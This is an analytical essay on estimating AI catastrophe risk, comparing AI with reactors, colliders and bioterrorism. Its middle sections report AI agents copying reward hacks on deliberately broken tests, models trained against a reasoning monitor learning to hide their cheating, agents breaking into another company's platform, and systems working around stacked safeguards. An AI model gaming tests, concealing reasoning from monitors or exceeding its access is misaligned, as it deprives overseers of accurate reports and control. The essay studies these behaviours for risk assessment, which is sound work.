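We can still check whether an overall estimate leaves enough room for error. A person who puts the total risk at 0.01%, but would put it at 5% if their main argument failed, can allow that argument at most a 1 in 500 chance of failing. Few arguments about the future of technology or politics deserve that much trust. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a median estimate of 2.13% for roughly the same event. By the same calculation, that estimate allows about a 40% chance of failure, so the possibility that the argument fails is not by itself a reason to raise it.

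### Objections to the formula

One objection is that the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because any argument that this won't destroy the world has some chance of being wrong. Ord and his colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a disaster, so keeping hold of it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't apply to AI, because people have described specific ways an AI system might cause a catastrophe. The formula still doesn't forbid AI, because it only gives a probability, which a government would have to weigh against the benefits of AI and the risks of doing without it.

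A more serious difficulty is that P(X | not A) is a guess. Ord and his colleagues concede that for colliders "we really have very little idea" what it should be. The guess matters a great deal for very low estimates. If the risk when the argument fails is 20% instead of 5%, the 0.01% estimate becomes 2%. If that risk stays at 5% but the argument has only a 1% chance of failing, the result is 0.06%. The first result is more than thirty times the second, while the same changes would leave the 10% estimate between about 10% and 11%. So the formula can show that 0.01% is too confident, but not what the estimate should be.

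The guess also depends on what evidence there is apart from the argument. If a proof that a bridge will stand contains an error, the bridge will probably still stand, because most bridges do. AI has no comparable record, so people return to their original disagreement. A sceptic might say that the risk would be 0.1% even if her favourite argument failed, which would make her corrected estimate only 0.02%. That is consistent, but her low figure now depends on a general belief that AI is safe, which she needs to defend separately.

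If an estimate near the middle of the probability range is wrong, the true risk might just as easily be lower as higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher.

Ord and his colleagues also apply the formula to their own work. Even if there were a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the 10% chance that they are right would still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate in their example to about one in ten million.

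Independent arguments can shrink the correction. If two arguments for the 0.01% figure each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, there is only a 1% chance that both fail. The corrected risk is then 0.06% instead of 0.51%. The black hole argument for the Large Hadron Collider was strong for this reason, since each layer would still hold if the previous one was wrong.

But two arguments can fail for the same reason. Someone might think AI is safe because progress will be slow, and also because people will learn to control it. If progress turns out to be fast, people will have less time to learn, so the second argument is more likely to fail too. If it fails in half of the cases where the first does, the corrected risk is 0.26%, about half of what it was with a single argument. A sceptic gets the full benefit of a second argument only if it doesn't share an assumption with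 the first.

### Whether AI has a number to correct

AI developers have mostly argued for safety in words, whereas reactor engineers and collider physicists published probabilities that others could check. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users' work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged that risk very low but not completely negligible. The formula cannot be applied to that judgment until the company expresses it as a probability.

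*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes applying the reactor engineers' method to AI. Assessors would trace the paths by which a system's features could lead to harm in society, then judge how likely and how severe each outcome is. Rasmussen's team could look up how often valves stuck, but an AI assessor mostly has to rely on judgment, so the faults that Lewis and colleagues found, such as thin data and accidents left out of the analysis, are likely to be worse. Lewis and colleagues also gave advice that seems good for AI. They recommended that where data are inadequate, analysts should still use the method to map how accidents could unfold, but should not feel pressed to put numbers on what they can't quantify.

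The division into theory, model and calculation is useful even when a safety argument contains no numbers. An inability argument, for example, holds that an AI system is not yet capable enough to cause a given harm. A developer might test whether a system can help a novice make a biological weapon and conclude from its poor performance that it can't. The theory is that such tests measure what matters in a real attack. The model, in Ord's sense, includes the assumption that the testers have brought out everything the system can do. The calculation is the scoring, which a software bug could spoil.

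If each of these has a 95% chance of holding up, the whole argument has about a 14% chance of failing. The chance of catastrophe is lower, because even if a model turned out to be more capable than its tests suggested, someone would still have to misuse it and succeed. The 5% used above can't be applied to this step, since it was for all AI systems until 2100 and not for a single model. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand when the argument fails, the model would add a risk of about 1 in 7,000. These inputs are invented, but a developer who puts the risk from such a model at one in a million would have to explain which of them is too high.

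## Accidents compared with systems that work around safeguards

Rasmussen's team could estimate how often a reactor would lose two pumps at once because accidental pump failures are not deliberately timed to coincide. A saboteur would wait for one pump to break before disabling the other. Risk analysts use "hazard" for a source of harm that does not respond to defences, such as a worn pump or an earthquake. An intelligent adversary observes the defences and adapts to them.

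In the collider, reactor and Shuttle cases, experts were judging the risk of accidents. An AI system that pursued a goal might work against its safeguards if they got in the way of that goal. Some people who worry about AI conclude that estimates based on accidents are too low for AI.

### What a repair is worth

Suppose a system has ten faults, each equally likely to cause an accident. Repairing nine of them cuts the risk of an accident by 90%. Now suppose an intruder has an 80% chance of finding each open fault. With all ten open, the intruder is almost certain to find at least one, since the chance of missing them all is about one in ten million. After nine repairs, the intruder still has an 80% chance of finding the last one.

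The table adds a much weaker searcher, who has only a 5% chance of finding each open fault.

| Faults still open | Accident risk compared with the start | Chance that the weak searcher gets in | Chance that the strong searcher gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 40% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 23% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 96% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 80% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nine repairs cut the weak searcher's chances from 40% to 5%, nearly as large a reduction as for accidents. An incompetent adversary is therefore not very different from a hazard. The difference becomes important when the searcher is skilled, so it should matter more for future AI systems than for early ones.

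These figures also apply only if somebody is searching. If the chance of a search is only 1%, the nine repairs reduce the risk from the strong searcher from 1% to 0.8%. Making a search ten times less likely would reduce it far more, from 1% to 0.1%. For AI, that would mean training systems that don't try to get past their safeguards.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The US government has tried to apply methods for assessing accident risk to an adversary. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed one in 2006, which covered 28 pathogens and toxins and used a method from nuclear safety. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, Richard Denning of the research organisation Battelle called the step from reactor accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward".

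The analysts drew an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way. It ran from how often a group would start an attack, through the choice of pathogen and target, to the medical response. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, both for matters of chance, such as whether anyone would detect the release, and for the terrorists' own decisions.

DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the council's committee advised against using the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee found some mathematical errors and needless complexity, but it also thought the basic approach was wrong. DHS had represented terrorists' decisions only as random variables, as one would for natural disasters, which the committee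 called "a fundamental problem". It thought the analysis should calculate the probability that terrorists choose a particular attack instead of assuming it at the start, as DHS had done.

The committee suggested several ways to get that result. In the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, it proposed keeping the tree but replacing each random terrorist choice with the one that would do the most expected damage. In another model, the government invests in defences, the terrorists observe them and pick the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the harm. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win.

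Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, worked through such a model with Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley, his colleagues at the US Military Academy. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* quotes Parnell as saying that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards "can provide a different risk ranking and may underestimate the risk".

A hypothetical example shows both errors. Suppose experts think a group has a 90% chance of choosing pathogen A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of choosing pathogen B, which would kill 5,000. Multiplying gives 900 expected deaths from A and 500 from B, so A ranks first and the total is 1,400. But a group that knows these death tolls and wants to kill as many people as possible will choose B, so B ranks first and the expected toll is 5,000. Treating this group's choice as random can understate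 the risk but not overstate it, because an average can't be higher than the largest number in it.

In a review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) objected that terrorists don't have that knowledge, since even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. If the group in the example wrongly believed that A was deadlier, it would kill 1,000 people, and the random model's 1,400 would be too high. DHS also said that its experts had already considered the terrorists' intelligence and aims when they gave their probabilities. It conceded only one mathematical error, which it said did not affect the results because it had reported each pathogen's risk as a share of the total.

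Barry Ezell, an army risk analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, a decision analyst at the University of Southern California, wrote the main methodological defence at DHS's request. They accepted that attack probabilities depend on defences, but thought experts could estimate the probabilities under current defences and revise them when the defences changed. Five of the seven risk specialists they polled agreed that event trees and similar methods were useful for assessing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to keep these methods and add others. Some of the seven did not know the 2006 assessment well, so the poll supports the general method more than DHS's use of it.

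Both sides had a stake in the dispute. DHS had commissioned the defence of its own work, and it complained that the decision model in the committee's report was one Parnell had been promoting at conferences. In practice, their positions were closer than they sounded. The committee recommended decision models in addition to event trees, and Parnell and his colleagues still wanted to use probabilities for terrorists' capabilities and for the consequences of an attack. After the final report appeared, DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt the recommendations it considered credible and substantiated.

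### When an estimate changes what it measures

Gerald Brown, another member of the committee, took the criticism further with the risk analyst Tony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Brown and Cox argue that an estimate of an attack's probability can become wrong once the attacker learns it. In their example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and a terrorist learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the government has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. He therefore chooses the third, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely have a probability of zero.

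An estimate can fulfil itself. If a terrorist tries whichever attack experts rank as most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true, even a random one. Publishing an earthquake forecast doesn't change the probability of the earthquake. An AI system, however, might well learn about its developer's safety plans, since developers publish many of them and models train on huge amounts of text.

Secrecy does not solve the whole problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, a terrorist can choose attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The government can cut the toll of one attack to 100,000, or of both to 200,000 each. If the terrorist knows only these odds, he will choose B, so the government should concentrate on B. But if he can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that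 he learns it would fail and switches to A. Protecting against both attacks then saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 from concentrating on B.

In Brown and Cox's example, the chance of a successful attack is 72% when the terrorist can research both attacks, compared with 60% when he can do no research. The chance of any attack falls from 100% to 72%, because he stays at home if neither would work, but he now attacks only when he knows he will succeed. These numbers don't support Brown and Cox's view that the risk is lowest when he can research both. Their argument is stronger when they say that a government can deter terrorists, unlike storms, by convincing them that attacks will fail.

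Past failures can also mislead a defender. Brown and Cox imagine the following record, in which the terrorists know which of their members are elite but the government doesn't.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The government sees only the bottom row and strengthens its defences against A. But B works about twice as well for either kind of attacker, and A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers usually chose it. If the new defences push everyone towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a log of broken safeguards. The log records what past models tried, which may not be what a more capable model would try after the developer had blocked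 those routes.

Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider knowledge that terrorists have and analysts lack. This seems right, but analysts can still account for their uncertainty about what terrorists know by giving a wide range of probabilities. Brown and Cox's examples show that an estimate can go badly wrong, but not how often this happens. Large biological attacks are also too rare for either side to test its method against past cases.

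### The argument about AI

People who apply this distinction to AI reason roughly as follows:

1. Accident methods assume that failures don't depend on the defences. A valve is no more likely to stick because the valve behind it is weak.
2. An AI system that pursues a goal may look for the places where its defences are weak.
3. Estimates carried over from colliders or reactors will therefore be too low for AI.

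The first premise is a fair description of accident methods, and US nuclear regulators act on it. They use probabilities for accidents, but for sabotage they require plant owners to be able to defeat an attacking force of a specified strength, however unlikely the attack.

People estimating AI risk are more likely to borrow the practice of multiplying the failure rates of safeguards than the figures from earlier cases. A reactor's meltdown rate is not a sound estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the bounds on collider risk depend on physics that has no equivalent for AI. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous action in a hundred. If the misses are independent, all three will miss the same action one time in a million. But a system that can work out what each safeguard misses will choose an action that all three miss, if there is one. If it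 has an independent 50% chance of finding a way past each safeguard, it has a 12.5% chance of getting past all three.

The risk also depends on the number of attempts. A million independent attempts, each with a one in a million chance of getting around a safeguard, give a 63% chance of at least one success. A hundred thousand copies of a model could make a million attempts by trying ten times each, although the developer should notice something wrong long before the last attempt.

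Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw ten contrasts between superintelligence and nuclear weapons in *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*. Two of these concern adversaries directly. Nuclear weapons aren't smarter than humanity, and they don't make their own plans, so a country that builds one doesn't have to worry that the weapon will decide not to be owned. Three others concern traits that would make a capable adversary harder to contain. Nuclear weapons don't replicate or improve themselves, and making one in a laboratory doesn't allow anyone to deploy 100,000 copies one week later.

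Yudkowsky and Soares also say that bomb designers know a weapon's approximate yield in advance, but Castle Bravo exploded with two and a half times its expected yield. Although a warhead has no plans, the governments that own warheads do, and they watch one another. Having plans therefore distinguishes AI from the feared ignition of the atmosphere, but much less from nuclear war.

These contrasts are with a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. The second premise leaves open whether it would look for ways around its safeguards, and a list of things that bombs can't do isn't evidence either way. Experiments on current systems provide some evidence on this question.

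### Evidence from current AI agents

AI agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks, for example by writing and running code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents learn from each other to cheat. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass it. The instructions prohibited getting around the tests, for example by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem.

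Working alone, agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Later, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

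Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The agents submitted their cheats openly, in code that anyone could read, and often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason. They were copying what the team seemed to allow. There is no sign in these experiments that they were trying to get around a safeguard, so they were not adversaries in the full sense.

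But the experiments do show that failures among AI agents can be far from independent. Suppose a developer assigns four agents to a task and relies on at least one of them to follow the rules. If each agent independently cheats 7% of the time, all four will cheat about once in 42,000 tasks. But if the first agent cheats 7% of the time, its work passes the check, and each of the others copies it with a probability of 94%, all four will cheat about once in 17 tasks. Reactor engineers call this problem common-cause failure, and it can occur even if no agent has a hostile aim.

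In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, also reported on a case outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI agents had broken into another company's platform during an evaluation. The second premise is therefore no longer purely hypothetical, at least for agents in the middle of a task.

### Why AI may be a weaker adversary than a terrorist

A terrorist group's enemies stay the same from month to month, but cheating by the agents in Vaid's experiments mostly didn't persist. The exception was within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

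This is good evidence that the misbehaviour came from the situation, so people should be slower to infer a lasting hostile aim from a story about a cheating model. However, a system might work around safeguards without a lasting aim if its task lasted for months and the safeguards stood in the way of finishing it. Vaid also says nobody knows whether cheats would have a lasting effect if they entered a shared memory or the text used to train later models.

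Defenders can use AI as well. The reviewer that caught nearly every cheat ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the cheats. Warnings from honest agents also helped. In teams where one agent had cheated, 61 of 80 others cheated if nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. But in those teams the system had not yet accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

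In the ten-fault example, if AI defenders repair each fault with a probability of 90% before the strong searcher starts, the searcher still has about a 57% chance of getting in. At 99%, this falls to about 8%. AI defenders could therefore make a large difference, but they would have to find and fix nearly every fault. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI can help much with the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. They argue that an AI able to help would already have to be very capable and very well aligned, and that people have no good way to check its solutions.

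The biggest difference from terrorism is that developers train the system themselves. They can shape it from the start, rehearse it thousands of times and change it when it does something alarming, which no intelligence service can do with a terrorist. Vaid's results suggest that training matters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat accepted in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and he cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that control over an AI's design could make it safer than a reactor, whose physics nobody can choose, but they say nobody understands AI systems well enough to have that control yet.

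### Earlier opponents that responded

The earlier cases from physics involved dangers that could not react to safeguards, but people have also dealt with many dangers that do. In computer security, defenders have faced intelligent adversaries for decades. When a software company releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals and hundreds of thousands of computers, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

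Bacteria respond to defences without having any aims. Penicillin kills the susceptible ones and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. The bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcus infections resistant to penicillin at one London hospital rose from about 14% in 1946 to more than half in 1948.

Training could similarly select for evasion in AI. Vaid describes work by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor that could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When they based part of the training reward on the monitor's verdict and trained hard enough, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. A developer could therefore end up with a system that gets around a safeguard even though no one, including the system, planned this. The result is also a reason to be cautious about the developers' advantage over intelligence services, since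 correcting a system can teach it to hide the fault.

In the dispute over signalling to extraterrestrials, the adversary, if one exists, might be far more intelligent than people. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. Martin Ryle, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, objected that hostile beings might receive it. In 2015 a group that included the writer David Brin and the entrepreneur Elon Musk called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. Supporters of sending them reply that Earth has leaked radio and radar signals for decades, so silence gives little protection. Opponents answer that a deliberate beam is much easier to detect.

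A calculation like the one physicists made for RHIC could not settle this dispute, because the danger depends on what the recipients would decide to do. The AI debate is similar in that respect, but AI developers have at least some influence over their systems' goals, while the senders have none over the recipients' goals.

Hackers and bacteria have done continual damage without ending civilisation, so an opponent that adapts to defences is not enough to cause a catastrophe. This is only modestly reassuring about AI, because most hackers want money or secrets, which are worth little unless society keeps working, and bacteria can't plan. These cases do show that a defence may stop working once opponents adapt to it. An estimate of AI risk that relies on today's safeguards therefore needs revising as AI systems change, even if nobody has made a mistake.

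### How far to move an estimate

The correction depends on whether an estimate already allows for systems that work around their safeguards. Suppose someone treats AI failures as accidents and puts the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.1%, but would put it at 10% if advanced systems persistently looked for ways around their safeguards. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that they will, her overall estimate should be about 0.6%. If she thinks there is a 20% chance, it should be about 2.1%. These inputs are invented, but they show that when the estimate based on accidents is very low, even a fairly small chance of such behavior can account for most of the overall risk.

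Most published forecasts of AI catastrophe already account for systems that work around safeguards. Participants in the 2022 tournament, for example, considered an AI that takes over critical systems by persuading their operators. Raising their estimates because AI might act as an adversary would count the same danger twice.

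## Learning from accidents when the technology changes quickly

An accident helps people judge future risk when later systems resemble the one that failed and someone survives to learn from the failure. An airliner crash may kill everyone on board, but investigators can recover the flight recorder, and other aircraft of the same model are still flying with the same type of part that broke. Nuclear reactors also meet both conditions fairly well, but colliders meet neither for the disasters that people feared. With AI, someone has so far survived to learn from each failure, but people disagree about how closely later systems resemble the ones that failed.

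### Reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators saw an indicator light go out and concluded that the valve had closed, but the light only showed whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal. They came to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

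The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out the changes it required after the Three Mile Island accident in *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980). Plant owners had to install direct indicators of valve position and instruments that show when the core is short of water. They also had to put a technical adviser on every shift and improve their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to what they saw without first working out what kind of accident was happening.

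The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had two design faults. When its cooling water boiled away, the nuclear reaction sped up. Its control rods also had graphite sections at the lower end, so pushing them in from the top briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. On 26 April 1986, with almost all the rods out, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button and the power surged. In a 1992 report, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency described the later changes to other reactors of this type. Engineers added neutron absorbers to the cores, enriched the fuel more, altered the rods and cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. Russia ran several of these reactors for decades afterwards, and none exploded.

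Smaller incidents preceded both accidents. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9% of full power, and they found the problem after about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactors at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the company had not passed this warning on to the plants. Soviet engineers noticed the effect of the graphite sections in 1983, during tests at Ignalina in Lithuania, but nobody had changed the rods at Chernobyl by the time of the accident three years later.

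Both conditions held in these cases, but the warnings still did no good. Someone forecasting AI risk who expects small failures to lead to repairs therefore has to allow for failures that people survive and understand but do nothing about.

Repairs also make the old record harder to use, because leaving out every accident whose cause has been fixed understates the risk. Someone estimating the risk of a meltdown today could leave out Three Mile Island and Chernobyl because engineers have fixed what went wrong there. She could also leave out Fukushima, where a tsunami flooded the backup power supplies, because regulators have since required better protection against floods and power loss. Her record would then contain no meltdowns, even though Fukushima happened after the earlier repairs and had a new cause.

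This problem is manageable for reactors because they change slowly. A plant may run for sixty years, so a fault that engineers find in one is likely to exist in others that still have decades to run.

### Colliders had to do without accidents

A strangelet disaster would have left nobody to investigate it, and smaller accidents at colliders were of a different kind. In September 2008, nine days after the first beam circulated in the Large Hadron Collider, an electrical connection between two magnets failed and tonnes of helium escaped into the tunnel. The machine stood idle for more than a year while engineers repaired or replaced 53 magnets. They learned a lot about electrical connections, but the accident gave them no evidence about whether collisions could make dangerous black holes.

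Physicists could assess the risk from particle colliders without relevant accidents to learn from because they had well-tested theory and evidence from cosmic rays. AI developers have nothing comparable, so they depend much more on learning from failures.

### How quickly AI changes

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. When its most difficult tier appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a test of reasoning across many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 74.2% on the same test, with tools.

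A developer who tested the best models of July 2025 would have correctly concluded that they could not do research-level mathematics. Fourteen months later, that conclusion would have been badly wrong about the best models available. Mathematics tests don't measure the ability to cause harm, but there is no obvious reason why more dangerous skills would not have improved over the same period.

Such speed has a precedent in nuclear weapons. The bombs of 1945 had yields of about 20 kilotons, and Castle Bravo reached 15 megatons in 1954. That is a 750-fold increase, or a doubling about every eleven months for almost nine years. But yield is a single quantity, and physicists knew what increasing it would do. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root of the yield, so a 750-fold increase in yield extends that distance about ninefold. Castle Bravo surprised its designers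 because it used a fuel that earlier American bombs had not.

The first condition is about whether the new technology resembles the old one, and rapid change leaves less time to check this. An improved AI model can do things that the previous model failed at completely, and nobody has an equivalent of the cube-root rule for predicting which things those will be.

### When inability arguments expire

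For most of their early models, developers relied on inability arguments, which hold that a system is too weak to cause a given harm. Such a finding may stay true of the model tested, but it becomes less useful as newer models replace that one. Even a model whose weights never change can become more capable when users give it better tools or find better ways to instruct it.

If a system has a fraction *f* of the capability needed for some harm, and capability doubles every *d* months, the finding that capability is too low to cause that harm stays true for *d* × log₂(1/*f*) months. A system with an eighth of the needed capability is three doublings away, so the finding stays true for 3*d* months.

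| Share of the needed capability | Doublings left | Lasts, if capability doubles every 3 months | Lasts, if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 3 months | 7 months |
| 1/8 | 3 | 9 months | 21 months |
| 1/64 | 6 | 18 months | 42 months |
| 1/1,000 | About 10 | 30 months | 70 months |

Both doubling times have some basis in measurement. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models use computing power when they choose AI research experiments, and found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Neither figure measures the ability to make a pathogen or escape a developer's control, and those abilities may not grow as smoothly.

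Estimating how far a system is from being dangerous is harder still. Suppose testers think a system has an eighth of the capability it would need, but could be wrong by a factor of four either way. If capability doubles every three months, their finding could stay valid for anywhere from 3 to 15 months. If their tests also drew out only half of what the system can do, three months of that time have already passed when they publish.

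Being much further from a dangerous level of capability adds little time. At the faster rate, a system a thousand times too weak would reach that level only 21 months later than one eight times too weak.

Developers' safety frameworks have dealt with outdated test results mainly by scheduling new tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but allowed six months of other improvements to build up between full assessments. If capability doubles every three months, it quadruples in six, so a model with slightly more than a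 quarter of the capability needed to reach a threshold could pass one assessment, and an improved version could cross the threshold before the next.

The frameworks also cover cases where a developer can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would give meaningful help to people trying to make biological or similar weapons. The company had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it now had to argue that its safeguards would stop misuse.

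If a system might act on its own goals, the argument that replaces an expired safety argument eventually has to address what the system would choose to do. Developers can test a system's abilities more directly than its motives, so an expired safety argument is a more serious problem than a lapsed certificate.

### How forecasters of AI progress did

An inability argument is partly a forecast, because it includes a judgment about how soon better systems will arrive. Such forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared eighteen months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months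 tended to take between six and eighteen.

Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025, he made a bolder forecast than most, that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

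The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

He attributes his slowness partly to a faster trend that began in 2024. He didn't know whether it would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Because the same trend affected most of the questions, his misses are closer to one big error than to a dozen separate ones.

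Some forecasts instead overestimated how fast AI would progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence within about two and a half years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data in July 2026, they raised this to about 75%. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

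The 2022 tournament offers a cleaner test because its participants gave probabilities in advance, and for many subjects besides AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on which superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that language models later achieved on three benchmarks.

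| Benchmark | What it tests | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

On each of the three benchmarks, the experts had given the actual result two to three and a half times the probability that the superforecasters had. The three results are far from independent, because a better language model tends to improve on all three benchmarks at once. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 17 to 1, but a fairer ratio is probably nearer 3 to 1. That is some evidence for the experts' view, but not enough to discredit the superforecasters as a group.

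### Whether errors about progress carry over to catastrophe

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress may have underestimated the risk of catastrophe only because they expected dangerous systems to arrive later, or not at all. The size of this effect is roughly known because forecasters have also given estimates that assume faster progress. The tournament superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was about four and a half times as high when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070. The 2026 expert panel doubled its estimate for mass death by 2100 when it assumed rapid progress.

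Correcting for forecasts of progress that were too slow should therefore raise such estimates by a similar factor, if the forecasters' views about the danger itself are sound. The correction might need to be larger, because the tournament's assumption covers the arrival of such AI in both 2030 and 2069, and 2030 would leave much less time to prepare. Even after the correction, the superforecasters' estimate would still be well below the experts', as it was in the tournament.

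There is only weak evidence that poor forecasts of AI progress might also be a sign of poor judgment about AI in general. The superforecasters did reasonably well across the 38 questions, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. A person can misjudge how fast models improve at mathematics and still judge well how people will respond to a danger. Underestimating AI may also have made some forecasters too pessimistic about safety, if more capable AI speeds up research on controlling it.

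It is also unclear whether AI forecasters' skill at ordinary questions carries over to a question about extinction. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones. A forecast for 2100 about an event without precedent is very far from a traditional question.

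### Institutions as a brake

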